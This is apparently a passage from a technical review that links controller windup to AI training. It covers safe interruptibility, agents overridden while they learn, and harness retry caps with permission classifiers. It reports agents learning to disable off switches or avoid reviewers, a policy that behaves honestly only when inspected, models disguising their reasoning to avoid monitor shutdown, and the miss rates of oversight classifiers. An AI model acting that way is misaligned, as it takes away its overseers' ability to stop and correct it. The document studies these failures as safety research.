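The control reading of this update comes from Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They pointed out that it is integral control: λ adds up the error C − d, and K is the integral gain. (The error is the measured value minus the target here, because a larger λ pushes the cost down.)

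Suppose K is 0.05 and the cost exceeds the limit by 0.5 for 100 updates, because the policy has not yet learned to avoid the hazards. The weight λ rises by 0.025 per update and reaches 2.5. Then the policy learns to avoid the hazards, and its cost drops to 0.1 below the limit. The weight falls by only 0.005 per update, so it takes 500 updates to return to zero. Meanwhile, training keeps penalising a policy that already complies, which will tend to make it too cautious. If the developer caps the weight at 1, it stops rising after 40 updates and needs only 200 to return to zero. But with that cap, a policy that needs a weight of 1.5 to stay within the limit would exceed it permanently.

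The block in this example resembles the closed isolating valve. The program applies the penalty in full, but the policy can't yet act on it, and the update can't detect this. If the policy is merely slow to learn, some of the growth in λ is useful, which makes windup hard to distinguish from ordinary integral action.

Stooke and colleagues' program also has a limit of the more familiar kind. To keep large weights from destabilising the training, it divides the objective by 1 + λ, so the cost receives a share λ/(1 + λ) of the total weight. That share is 50% when λ is 1, 90% when it is 9 and 99% when it is 99. Raising λ above 9 therefore hardly changes the training, but the update keeps increasing λ. With the slack in the example, λ would take 18,000 updates to fall from 99 back to 9, and the cost would keep at least 90% of the weight throughout.

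In most of the simulated robot tasks that Stooke and colleagues tried, the standard update made the cost overshoot its limit or oscillate around it. The weight lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, so it peaked just as the cost came back to the limit. A larger K reduced the oscillation but also the reward, because the weight swung between its extremes. Adding a proportional term damped the cost and kept the reward high over a wide range of K, and a derivative term could prevent the overshoot. Their controller keeps its running sum from going below zero but does not cap it. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained training, notes that the extra terms give the developer more settings to tune.

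Other designs limit the program's memory of past errors. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) uses a PI controller to adjust the cost limit itself during training, and the controller sums only a fixed number of recent errors. In the example above, a sum over the last 20 updates would never take λ past 0.5, and λ would return to zero 17 updates after the cost fell. But λ would also drop to zero whenever the cost stayed exactly at its limit for 20 updates, even if the policy still needed the penalty. Sootla and colleagues avoid this because their controller sets the change in the cost limit at each step, so the limit keeps its value when the change is zero. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds a batch of recent runs fixed and solves a one-variable problem for the multiplier, instead of adding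 the latest error as the standard method does.

Running sums also appear in language-model training. *EntroPIC* (2025) uses a PI controller to keep a model's entropy near a target. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. The controller's integral term adds up all the earlier entropy errors.

### Freezing the sum in BCPPO

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) adds conditional integration to Stooke's controller. The method is meant for rare, harmful events, which an average can hide. A policy that does no harm in 95% of runs can stay within its limit on average cost even if some of the other runs go very badly. BCPPO trains five networks to predict future cost and penalizes actions on which their predictions disagree. The weight λ multiplies both this penalty and the ordinary cost, so both drop out of the training objective when λ is zero.

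After each batch, the program takes the error e, the average cost minus the limit, and computes

- J = I + e
- v = λ + Kp·e + Ki·J + Kd·(e − previous e)
- new λ = v, cut off at 0 and 50

where I is the stored sum and J a candidate for its new value, which the program discards if v is beyond a limit and e pushes it further out. A further rule applies when λ is at a limit and the error reverses: the program clips the sum to help λ return to its range.

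That further rule matters because the update accumulates twice. The weight λ carries over from one batch to the next, and the program adds Ki·J to it each time. With the gains Hou and colleagues use (0.2, 0.02 and 0.05), a constant excess of 0.5 takes λ to its ceiling at the 91st update and freezes the sum at 45. If the cost then drops to 0.1 below the limit, the sum still adds almost 0.9 to λ at every update. Freezing alone would leave λ at the ceiling for about another 440 updates, though the delay would not grow with the length of the block.

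Hou and colleagues prove that the integral contribution can't grow while λ is at a limit and the error pushes outward. The proof is short because the program discards every addition under exactly those conditions. They acknowledge that it does not show that the weight or the policy settles, or that the two are stable together.

They also switched the protection off in three tasks, with five training runs for each. The average cost in the worst 5% of test episodes rose in all three, with the largest increase, from 0.414 to 0.668, in a navigation task called Button1. The results varied too much between runs to claim statistical significance. Each policy also had only 20 test episodes, so the worst 5% is a single episode.

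Removing the protection probably raised the cost because of windup at the floor, which makes the agent too lax. Windup at the ceiling makes the agent too cautious, so if that were the only kind, removing the protection should have lowered the cost. In the main experiments, the average cost usually ended far below the limit, for example at 0.152 against a limit of 0.65 on Button1. Without protection, each safe batch makes the sum more negative. When the cost rises again, λ stays at or near zero until the sum has recovered, and the penalty for disagreement is missing as well.

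### Feeding the cut-off output back in SPPID

Windup at the floor is the problem that Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues (2026), in *SPPID*, set out to solve. Their setting is more general than reinforcement learning: a program adjusts some variables to minimise a function while respecting constraints. They treat the minimisation as the plant, the constraint violations as its measured outputs and the multipliers as the control inputs. For a constraint that must hold exactly, they use an ordinary PID controller. For one that only sets an upper limit, they use

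- μ = max(0, ξ + kp·g)
- ξ̇ = ki·(μ − ξ)

Here g is the amount by which the variables exceed the limit, and it is negative when they are below it. The multiplier is μ, the stored state is ξ, and ξ̇ is the rate of change of ξ. The second line uses μ after the cut-off at zero, so information about the saturation reaches the stored state.

When ξ + kp·g is positive, nothing is cut off, so μ equals ξ + kp·g. Substituting this into the second line gives ξ̇ = ki·kp·g, which means ξ just adds up the violation over time, scaled by ki·kp.

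When ξ + kp·g is negative, μ is zero and the second line becomes ξ̇ = −ki·ξ. This equation no longer contains the violation g, so further slack can't drive the state ξ down. The state decays towards zero, losing about 63% of its value in a time of 1/ki.

The two cases are a compact form of back-calculation. With v = ξ + kp·g, the second line equals ξ̇ = ki·kp·g + ki·(μ − v). The tracking time constant equals the integral time, as is usual for a PI controller, and both are 1/ki.

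If ki = 0.1, kp = 1, ξ starts at zero and the slack is 1 for 100 time units, an unprotected integrator falls to −10. If the variables then exceed the limit by 0.5 and stay there, the multiplier remains at zero for another 190 time units. In SPPID, ξ is still zero when the violation begins, so the multiplier rises to 0.5 immediately.

Centorrino and colleagues prove that a state that starts at zero or above never becomes negative, because at zero its rate of change is ki·max(0, kp·g), which can't be negative. They also prove much more about the whole loop than Hou and colleagues do. For convex problems, in which any local minimum is also the overall minimum, the variables and multipliers converge to a solution, and under stronger conditions they do so exponentially fast. But training a neural network is not a convex problem. Their numerical examples come from optimisation, game theory and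 predictive control, and they don't test whether the design would help in training an agent.

### Steering a model's activations

Integral terms can also act on a model after its training. Each layer of a neural network produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. In activation steering, a developer adds another list of numbers, the steering vector, to these activations to change the model's behaviour. Developers often find the vector by averaging the activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts, such as toxic and harmless ones, and subtracting one average from the other.

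*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) shows that several of these methods amount to proportional control, with the difference as the error and layers in place of time steps. Like any proportional controller, they can leave a lasting offset. PID Steering adds two terms, the sum of the differences at all earlier layers and the change since the previous layer. In tests on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and an untrained 150-layer network, the integral term removed the offset but first pushed the activations well past their target, because the sum had grown over the early layers and began to shrink only after the error changed sign.

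The steering law neither caps the sum nor freezes it. Nguyen and colleagues rely on the derivative term, and prove that it does not increase the first overshoot. Their stability proof also requires a sufficiently small integral gain. This approach is reasonable because nothing blocks the steering in their model, so the overshoot is the ordinary kind. The sum also can't grow during a task, because it runs from the first layer to the last and the developer computes the vectors in advance from sample prompts.

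The method cut Gemma 2 2B's share of toxic outputs from 4.17% to 0.51%. The best earlier method reached 0.68%, but the gap between the two is smaller than the variation between runs. Nguyen and colleagues also used the new method to suppress refusals, so that models complied with harmful requests. An overshoot therefore makes a model too cautious only if the method is being used to make it more cautious.

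A controller that sums errors over time could wind up while the model is running. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) steer a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. To make the arm move higher, their PID controller measures the error between the arm's height and a target, then sets the activation of ten selected neurons. Its integral term sums the errors since the first step. Babu and colleagues limit the controller's output to between 0 and 20 because stronger intervention spoiled the task, but they describe no limit on the sum.

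The target makes this risky because it is twice the arm's starting height and higher than the unsteered arm ever went, so the error tends to keep the same sign. Suppose the arm starts at 1 metre and stays there. With Babu and colleagues' gains of 4 for the proportional term and 0.5 for the integral term, the output reaches the ceiling of 20 at step 32 of an episode that can last 900, and the sum keeps growing. They also give a control horizon of 20 steps. If the sum restarts at that interval, the output peaks at 14, below the ceiling.

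Their results suggest that the PID controller's output stayed well below its ceiling. Holding the neurons at a constant 20 cut the average success rate from 71.4% to 27.4%, and a controller stuck at its ceiling should have done about as badly. Under the PID controller, the rate was 71%. But it also did little steering, since the arm's average height stayed within half a centimetre of the unsteered value in all four groups of tasks. A second controller, trained by reinforcement learning to weigh height against success, did slightly better on the tasks, at 73.9%.

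### The corrector winds up, not the agent

In all these systems, the agent or model plays the role of the plant, and the software that corrects it holds the stored sum. When that sum winds up, the correction continues after the agent has complied, or resumes late after the agent has begun to violate the constraint. An agent that pushed harder after each override would be the reverse case, because the agent itself would store the pressure. Multiplier windup is therefore real windup in machine learning, but it isn't evidence that agents wind up.

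The agent also does not keep the sum after training. BCPPO, for example, keeps only the policy network and discards the multiplier and the five cost predictors. A long period of excessive penalty can still change the policy's weights, however, making the agent cautious in a way that later slack will not reverse.

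## Training agents that are overridden while they learn

A half-trained agent may need someone to stop it many times, and those overrides can affect what it learns.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes. The person only wanted to get it out of the rain, but the robot learned from the shutdowns as if they were part of its job.

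### The off-switch gridworld

The consequences are more serious if the agent can disable the override. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small test world for this case. The agent moves one cell at a time, gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. The direct route passes through a cell where a supervisor stops the agent half the time. A longer route crosses a button that disables the interruption.

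Suppose the direct route takes 6 steps and the detour 8, and a run that the supervisor stops returns 0.

| Route | Return without interruptions | Average return with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 44 | 22 |
| Detour over the button | 42 | 42 |

An agent scored on its actual returns values the direct route at 22 and the detour at 42, so it takes the detour. An agent that values each route as if nobody would interrupt it puts the direct route at 44 and the detour at 42, so it goes straight ahead and gets stopped half the time.

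Even uncommon interruptions can have this effect. With these numbers, the detour earns more reward on average whenever the chance of an interruption is above 2/44, or about 4.5%. In the original gridworld, an interruption reduces the reward even more, because an agent held in place keeps losing 1 per step until the run ends at step 100. The direct route would then average −28.

An agent that has learned the detour will take it at the start of a new run, before anyone has blocked it. This differs from windup, in which a controller must be blocked during the current run before it has accumulated error to release.

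### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong looked for agents that learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. If π is the agent's policy, the applied actions follow

- INT(π) = θ·I·π_INT + (1 − θ·I)·π

Here I is a number from 0 to 1 that indicates whether the current situation calls for an interruption, and π_INT is what the agent does while interrupted, such as backing away from a cliff. The probability that the agent obeys the interruption is θ.

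A policy is safely interruptible if interruptions don't affect how well it would eventually act without them. More exactly, for every choice of I and π_INT, there must be some way of raising θ towards 1 that lets the agent's own policy become as good as the best policy for a world with no further interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong compare the two policies starting from the situations the interrupted agent reaches.

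Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic algorithms that keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After every step the program moves one entry towards a new estimate. Leaving out the discount on later rewards, the new estimates are

- Q-learning: r + the highest Q(s′, ·)
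- Sarsa: r + Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and a′ is the action applied there.

In the interruption cell, the agent can go on, for a total return of 44, or stay, for a total return of 0. When the supervisor holds the agent in place, the applied action is "stay", so the agent attributes the return of 0 to staying. Q-learning updates the value of the earlier route choice using the higher value, 44. Sarsa uses the value of the applied action, which averages 22 when the supervisor steps in half the time. As a result, Q-learning learns to go straight ahead, while Sarsa learns to take the detour.

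The repair for Sarsa changes one term. The program uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy in the new situation, even if the supervisor applied a different one. The agent's policy in the interruption cell is to go on, so the estimate returns to 44. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this version, Safe Sarsa, is safely interruptible.

Their proofs require the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often. If the supervisor always stopped the agent in the interruption cell, it would never learn the value of continuing, so θ has to start below 1 and rise slowly. One workable schedule is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant no greater than 1. With c at 1, the agent would disregard about 7% of calls to interrupt it at step one million and about 5% at step one billion. This is a drawback in a safety mechanism, particularly near a hazard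 such as a cliff. A smaller c reduces these figures but leaves fewer chances to explore.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of the result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offer it as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent must resist being shut down. However, no real computer could run that agent. Hudson (2025) also objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* that safe interruptibility works only if the agent's description of the world leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signals.

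Like clamping, safe interruptibility aims to keep the length of a block from mattering. A safely interruptible agent ends up with the same policy however often people interrupt it, provided it still explores enough. But clamping works immediately, while safe interruptibility is guaranteed only in the limit of infinite training. Q-learning also differs from clamping because it keeps learning during an override, using the action that the supervisor chose. In this respect it is closer to back-calculation.

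### Modified-action decision processes

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to other algorithms and other kinds of interference. The usual model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, specifies how the world responds to each action and what reward follows. Langlois and Everitt add a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is applied in situation s when the agent's policy is π. They call π the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy. These correspond to the computed output v and the applied output u in the control law.

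Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the agent before letting it act. In this model, an agent can avoid modification either by steering towards situations with less oversight, for example by disabling an off switch, or by changing its policy so that the supervisor has no reason to step in.

What an algorithm learns depends on the quantity that it estimates or maximises.

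| Algorithm | What it learns from | Override of the current action | Later overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best available next action | Ignores | Ignores |
| Virtual Sarsa | Next action drawn from its own policy | Ignores | Ignores |
| Empirical Sarsa | Next action actually applied | Ignores | Avoids if costly |
| Evolution strategies | Total reward actually received | Avoids if costly | Avoids if costly |

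Virtual Sarsa is the repaired version of Sarsa, and empirical Sarsa is the ordinary version. In some environments, empirical Sarsa has no stable solution. Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and move towards those that earn more reward.

Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides even though it is on-policy, meaning that it learns about the policy it follows. Being on-policy or off-policy (able to learn about one policy while following another) therefore does not determine whether an algorithm ignores overrides, contrary to what Leike and colleagues had suggested.

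Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in a world where the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but ends up in the place it didn't choose one time in ten. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the scoring earns 1 more in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort, for a reward of −3.

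| Algorithm | Where it goes | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Behaves honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent would average 1.8. Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Evolution strategies earned the most by producing an agent that behaves well only when inspected. Q-learning earned the least, because the supervisor caught its agent every time and the agent never adjusted. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning is still arguably preferable, because the supervisor can see from its failures that the scoring is flawed.

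Learning algorithms that ignore overrides also do worse at keeping the agent itself safe. In another gridworld from Leike and colleagues, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but most of its actions are then random. The two algorithms that left the off switch alone, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it but disabled the switch. Virtual Sarsa's off-switch result was less reliable than the others, with individual runs alternating between strategies during training.

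### When information about the override backfires

Back-calculation corrects windup in a fixed controller by feeding back the control signal that was actually applied. The off-switch example suggests that giving an agent this information during training could do harm, because the agent can learn from it to avoid being overridden.

The results for evolution strategies and empirical Sarsa support this. Both learn from what actually happened, and both disabled the off switch. Leike and colleagues got the same result with A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm, which learned to press the button that disables the switch within a million training steps.

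The general claim does not hold for Q-learning. Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and it did not learn to press the button. But they had to change their program so that Rainbow learned from the action the supervisor applied instead of the one the agent had proposed. Suppose the program in the example records the agent's proposal, "go on", even when the supervisor holds the agent in place. Going on from the interruption cell then seems to return 44 half the time and 0 the other half. Its value falls to 22, no other action there looks better, and the agent learns to take the detour. So for Q-learning, accurate information about the applied action prevents avoidance, just as it prevents windup in a controller.

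Langlois and Everitt make the same point about the whisky. A designer who wants a Q-learning agent to avoid drinking it can report the action the agent intended, so that the random movements appear to be part of the environment. The designer can choose between the two treatments for each kind of interference, but only when the modification depends on what the policy does in the current situation. A supervisor who inspects the whole policy doesn't meet that condition.

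The reversal holds in a narrower form. An override gives a learner the applied action and the reward that followed. Knowing the action lets the learner attribute the result to the right choice. The agent learns to avoid overrides when the algorithm also credits the later reward to the agent's earlier choices, such as which route to take. An ordinary PI controller makes no such choices, so it can't learn to avoid saturation from back-calculation.

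A detail of Rainbow's design supports this. The standard version adds up the real rewards from several steps before relying on an estimate. Leike and colleagues reduced this to one step because an agent that counted three steps quickly learned to avoid the whisky. When the agent counts real rewards from more steps, the interference has more effect on how it values the choices that came before.

### Policy gradients and masked updates

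Developers usually train language-model agents with policy gradients, which Orseau and Armstrong left as an open problem. These methods adjust the policy directly, in proportion to

- A · ∇ log π(a | s)

summed over the steps of a run. The second factor is the change in the weights that would make action a more likely in situation s. The advantage, A, measures how much better the run went than expected, so the update makes an action more likely after a good result and less likely after a bad one.

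*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) derives how an override affects this update. The paper defines the applied policy as the mixture g·π_interv + (1 − g)·π, where g is 1 when the supervisor is in control and 0 otherwise. The supervisor's policy does not depend on the agent's weights, so its gradient with respect to those weights is zero. Overridden steps therefore contribute nothing to the update, and the agent learns only from the remaining steps, where the ordinary update applies.

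Masking the overridden steps closely resembles conditional integration, which discards the update while the output is blocked. But the mask does not stop an agent from learning to avoid the override. In the off-switch gridworld, the agent chooses its route before it reaches the interruption cell, where the supervisor acts. Suppose it takes each route half the time, so its average return is 32. The direct route has an advantage of 12 if the supervisor does not interrupt and −32 if the supervisor does, which averages −10. The detour to the button has an advantage of 10. The mask removes only the overridden steps, so the choice of route still gets its full update, and the agent becomes more likely to take the detour.

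Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding interrupted runs completely is likely to introduce a bias of its own. Discarding them would work in this example, because the remaining direct runs all return 44. But suppose a shortcut returns 46 half the time and causes a spill worth −50 the other half, and the supervisor stops the agent whenever a spill is about to happen. With the interrupted runs discarded, the shortcut appears to return 46 every time, so the agent prefers it to the safe route. Without a supervisor, the shortcut would return −2 on average.

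Another remedy is to replace the missing part of a run with an estimate of how it would have continued. Leike and colleagues mention a proposal by Riedl and Harrison to continue the run in simulation after an interruption. The agent would then compare 44 with 42 again, but only if the simulation is accurate, which in the spill example means that it includes the spill.

Langlois and Everitt also tried REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, on a one-step task in which the actions the policy favoured most were the least likely to be applied. REINFORCE averaged −0.54, compared with −0.46 for the algorithms that ignored the modification and 0.55 for evolution strategies. It neither ignored the modification nor learned to exploit it, and Langlois and Everitt leave a full explanation to later work. There is therefore no simple theoretical rule for policy-gradient algorithms, though the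 off-switch results with A2C show that they can learn to avoid modification.

### A drone that loses track during an override

An override during training can affect an agent's memory as well as its weights. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to reach a destination among ten other aircraft, with a supervisor sometimes taking over the steering. The drone's policy, a recurrent network, kept proposing actions and updating its memory during an override, even though the drone was following the supervisor's commands.

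The training used the mask described above, and the agent still updated its estimate of future reward from what really happened. By the argument above, the drone could have learned to avoid overrides it could influence. But in training the overrides started at random times, whatever the drone was doing, so it had little opportunity to learn this. Conrad and colleagues did not test whether it did. Only the evaluation included overrides triggered by a close encounter, which a drone could learn to prevent or provoke.

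They did find problems after the supervisor handed back control. They flew matched pairs of missions, one with an override and one without, and counted the pairs in which only the overridden mission failed.

| Overrides during the flight | Missions lost because of them |
|---|---|
| Four of 5 steps | About 30% |
| Two of 10 steps | About 37% |
| One of 20 steps | About 48% |
| Three of 10 steps | About 35% |

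The length of the longest unbroken override mattered more than the total time overridden. This resembles windup, since a stored sum can also recover between overrides. To separate the effects of memory and position, Conrad and colleagues put the memory from an interrupted flight into a drone that had flown without interruption. This raised the rate of later collisions by 4.6%, so the altered memory did harm even when the drone was in the right place. The drone's displacement during the override also contributed to collisions.

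However, the memory seems to have become less informative, with no sign that it built up a push in one direction. Linear readouts recovered less about the drone's past surroundings after an override. Clearing the memory at handback made collisions more common because it also removed useful information about the other aircraft.

The remedy was to give the network the action its policy had proposed and a signal showing whether the supervisor had replaced it, in addition to the drone's recent movements. Compared with a network trained with the same overrides but without the extra inputs, three new designs with those inputs reduced collisions after handback from 15% to 4–6% and lost missions from 23% to 7–14%. In a smaller test with one human operator and 40 flights per design, lost missions fell from about 65% to 21–25%.

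These results are further evidence against the broad form of the reversal. The network received both the proposed and the applied action, which back-calculation also uses, and became better at resuming control. The simulation was two-dimensional and simplified, so the figures may not apply to real aircraft.

### Learning from the correction

An agent that ignores overrides also fails to learn why they happened. Ma and colleagues point out that masking leaves a policy unreliable in the situations that trigger the most interventions, because it learns least there. A common remedy adds a separate training signal that rewards the agent for imitating the supervisor's action. Their own method, which does not use policy gradients, stores the corrected action and learns its value. They prove that this still leads to the best policy if the supervised behaviour is always at least as good as the agent's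 own.

*Q-OIL* (2026) also treats interventions as something to learn from. It models the person with two functions, one for when they step in and one for what they do instead, and both can depend on recent history. Of the three ways to treat a pilot's push, this one treats the override as a command, whereas safe interruptibility treats it as a limit.

*Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) trains language-model agents to accept a partner's helpful interventions in a joint discussion and resist misleading ones. This is sensible for advice but would be a poor rule for stop commands, because the agent would decide which ones to obey.

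### Training language-model agents

The usual training objective for language-model agents lets an override affect how training judges the choices that came before it. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a standard setup in which the agent receives a single reward at the end of the task. Ordinary policy-gradient training then judges every choice by how the complete run turned out. This method counts every real step in the run, unlike Rainbow, which avoided the off switch's influence by counting only one at a time.

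Suppose an agent can submit its work through a reviewer, who stops half the runs, or through a slower channel with no reviewer. If each stopped run scores zero, training penalizes the agent's earlier decision to use the reviewer, even if the program excludes from training every step after the reviewer intervenes. The agent can learn to use the other channel without wanting to survive or understanding the reviewer's purpose.

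Developers already use one kind of interruption in training, the cutoff, and models learn to avoid it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes ThinkPrune, which gives no reward to any answer that exceeds a length limit and tightens the limit over successive rounds. The model learns from the returns it actually receives to shorten its reasoning. Developers want this avoidance because the model can avoid the cutoff only by finishing sooner, whereas an agent may have other ways to avoid a human override.

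Partial credit weakens the incentive to avoid interruption but may not remove it. In *FrogNano* (2026), a coding agent that solves its task but runs into a limit on length, turns or time receives 0.5 instead of zero. If the off-switch gridworld gave half of the 44 reward for an interrupted run, the direct route would average 33, still less than the detour's 42. The direct route would be better only if the reward for an interrupted run exceeded 40. Above 44, the agent would do best to get itself interrupted. Utility indifference aims for the exact value at which the agent has no reason to avoid or seek interruption.

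Some training explicitly rewards an agent for not being overridden. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains a research agent in an environment that sometimes forces it to call a tool, and adds a reward for fully correct answers reached without a forced call. The agent can earn this reward by calling the right tools unprompted, which is presumably the intention. The reward would be risky if the agent could disable the mechanism that forces the calls.

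In contrast, *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) includes interruptions in the training data. Its method cuts some chains of reasoning short, has the model complete its answer from there, and trains on these runs along with the full ones. A shortened run can therefore still earn a full reward for a correct answer. This method suits interruptions that let the agent finish its work, but not those that end the task.

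Other researchers change the reward so that overrides no longer affect which choice is best. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent should perform well however long it runs, without preferring to run longer. In gridworlds, the trained agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures. Hudson objects that the underlying approach can reduce performance, and that it treats even a tiny chance of continuing through a shutdown command as certain.

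Hudson also uses a version of the off-switch gridworld. Forbidding the agent to refuse a shutdown gives it a reason to press the button first, and rewarding it for accepting gives it a reason to trigger shutdowns on purpose. Hudson proposes rewarding the agent, at the moment it chooses, with what the choice would be worth if it refused all shutdowns, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them. With the numbers above, the agent gets 44 + δ for going direct and accepting, at most 42 + δ for taking the detour, and 44 for going direct and refusing, so it goes direct and accepts.

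This gives an agent trained on rewards the same comparison that Q-learning makes, 44 against 42. The method depends on predicting well what would happen without the shutdown, and it doesn't discourage ways of preventing shutdown that have no downside for the agent. It worked in gridworld training. Hudson also tested it on language models, where it greatly reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to keep a monitor from shutting them down. That test changed only the prompt, so it doesn't show how training on such a reward would change the weights.

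None of these studies trains a language-model agent under human overrides and then measures whether it has learned to avoid them. The reviewer example could be used to test this. The reviewer would stop half the runs at random, and the program would mask the overridden steps for every agent. For some agents, stopped runs would count as failures. For the rest, each stopped run would receive the average score of the runs the reviewer let through, which is a fair estimate only because the stops are random. If the argument from the off-switch gridworld carries over, only the agents whose stopped runs count as failures should move to the channel without a reviewer.

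## Limits on retries and informative refusals while an agent runs

Once an agent is in use, its weights are fixed, so a refusal no longer trains it. The developer can still decide how many attempts the harness allows after a refusal and what text the refusal adds to the transcript. Capping attempts corresponds to clamping, and giving a reason with the refusal corresponds to back-calculation.

### A cap on attempts

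Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a rule of this kind. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier checks the agent's riskier actions in place of a person. If the classifier denies three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness stops the agent and hands the decision to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. The same limits still applied when auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

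The cap stops an agent after the third denial whether the agent is merely persistent or has wound up, just as conditional integration held the sum at 0.5 however long the block lasted. But conditional integration also keeps the excess out of the stored state, while the cap leaves three denials in the transcript, where they remain if the agent resumes. Recording only one refusal in the transcript, however often the agent repeated the attempt, would copy conditional integration more closely.

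A cap of one would be too strict, because the classifier makes mistakes. In a test on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's own staff, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If every block ended the session, a session with 200 harmless actions would have a 45% chance of finishing. With a cap of three in a row, a mistaken block usually leads to one retry. The limit of 20 is stricter in long sessions, because it applies to a running total that permitted actions don't reduce. At the same error rate, mistaken blocks alone would reach that limit after about 5,000 actions.

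The classifier also let through 17% of a small set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be 43% over three attempts and 98% over twenty. Real attempts are not independent, because the classifier will often judge a repeated action the same way, but a low cap on retries still matters when the check is imperfect.

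A cap also ends legitimate retries after technical faults. Suppose an overloaded server accepts one write in four. Three attempts all fail 42% of the time, and ten all fail only 6% of the time. A harness can avoid many of these failures by counting refusals and faults separately, with a higher limit for faults. Retrying is still risky for actions such as payments, where a lost reply leaves it unclear whether the action went through and a retry could duplicate it.

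### Handing the decision to a person

The pause helps only if the person examines the request. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless. To test whether people catch a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

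Their catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A harness that pauses too often may therefore make the human review it depends on less reliable. People are more critical of larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A pause after repeated refusals should probably look more like a plan, with a short account of what the agent is trying to do and what blocked it, than like another request to approve a command.

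### LEANGUARD and refusals with a reason

For an agent, the counterpart of the gap used in back-calculation is information about what the harness blocked, why, and what would make the action permissible. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals with and without this information.

LEANGUARD is a program that checks every tool call before it runs. Its policies are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A policy contains permits, requirements and forbids, and the program allows a call only if

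- at least one permit covers it,
- every requirement that applies to it holds,
- no forbid applies to it, and
- the check runs without an error.

Under the last condition, the program refuses a call when evidence is missing. It takes evidence from the live database and its own record of earlier events, so an agent can't satisfy a requirement by claiming that a customer has agreed. Sankar and colleagues prove that the program's decisions match the formal meaning of the policy. The proof does not cover mistakes in the policy, and it assumes that every consequential call passes through the check.

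Suppose an agent tries to exchange an item before the customer has confirmed the exchange. From a bare denial, the agent learns only that the call did not run. Feedback adds the names of the failed rules and a hint to ask the customer for confirmation. After the customer confirms, the agent can send the call again, and the program lets it through once.

The researchers tested five Qwen models on 278 customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark. LEANGUARD reduced the number of forbidden calls that the agents carried out from at least 33 to zero, which its design guarantees. Feedback reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. With feedback, agents also met the missing requirement and then completed the action 48 times, up from 34.

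| Model | Attempts per denied action, bare denial → feedback | Recoveries | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1.4 → 1.4 | 5 → 5 | 41.4% → 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.9 → 1.4 | 8 → 13 | 66.9% → 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.6 → 1.5 | 9 → 12 | 79.5% → 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.5 → 1.2 | 9 → 8 | 80.9% → 83.1% |
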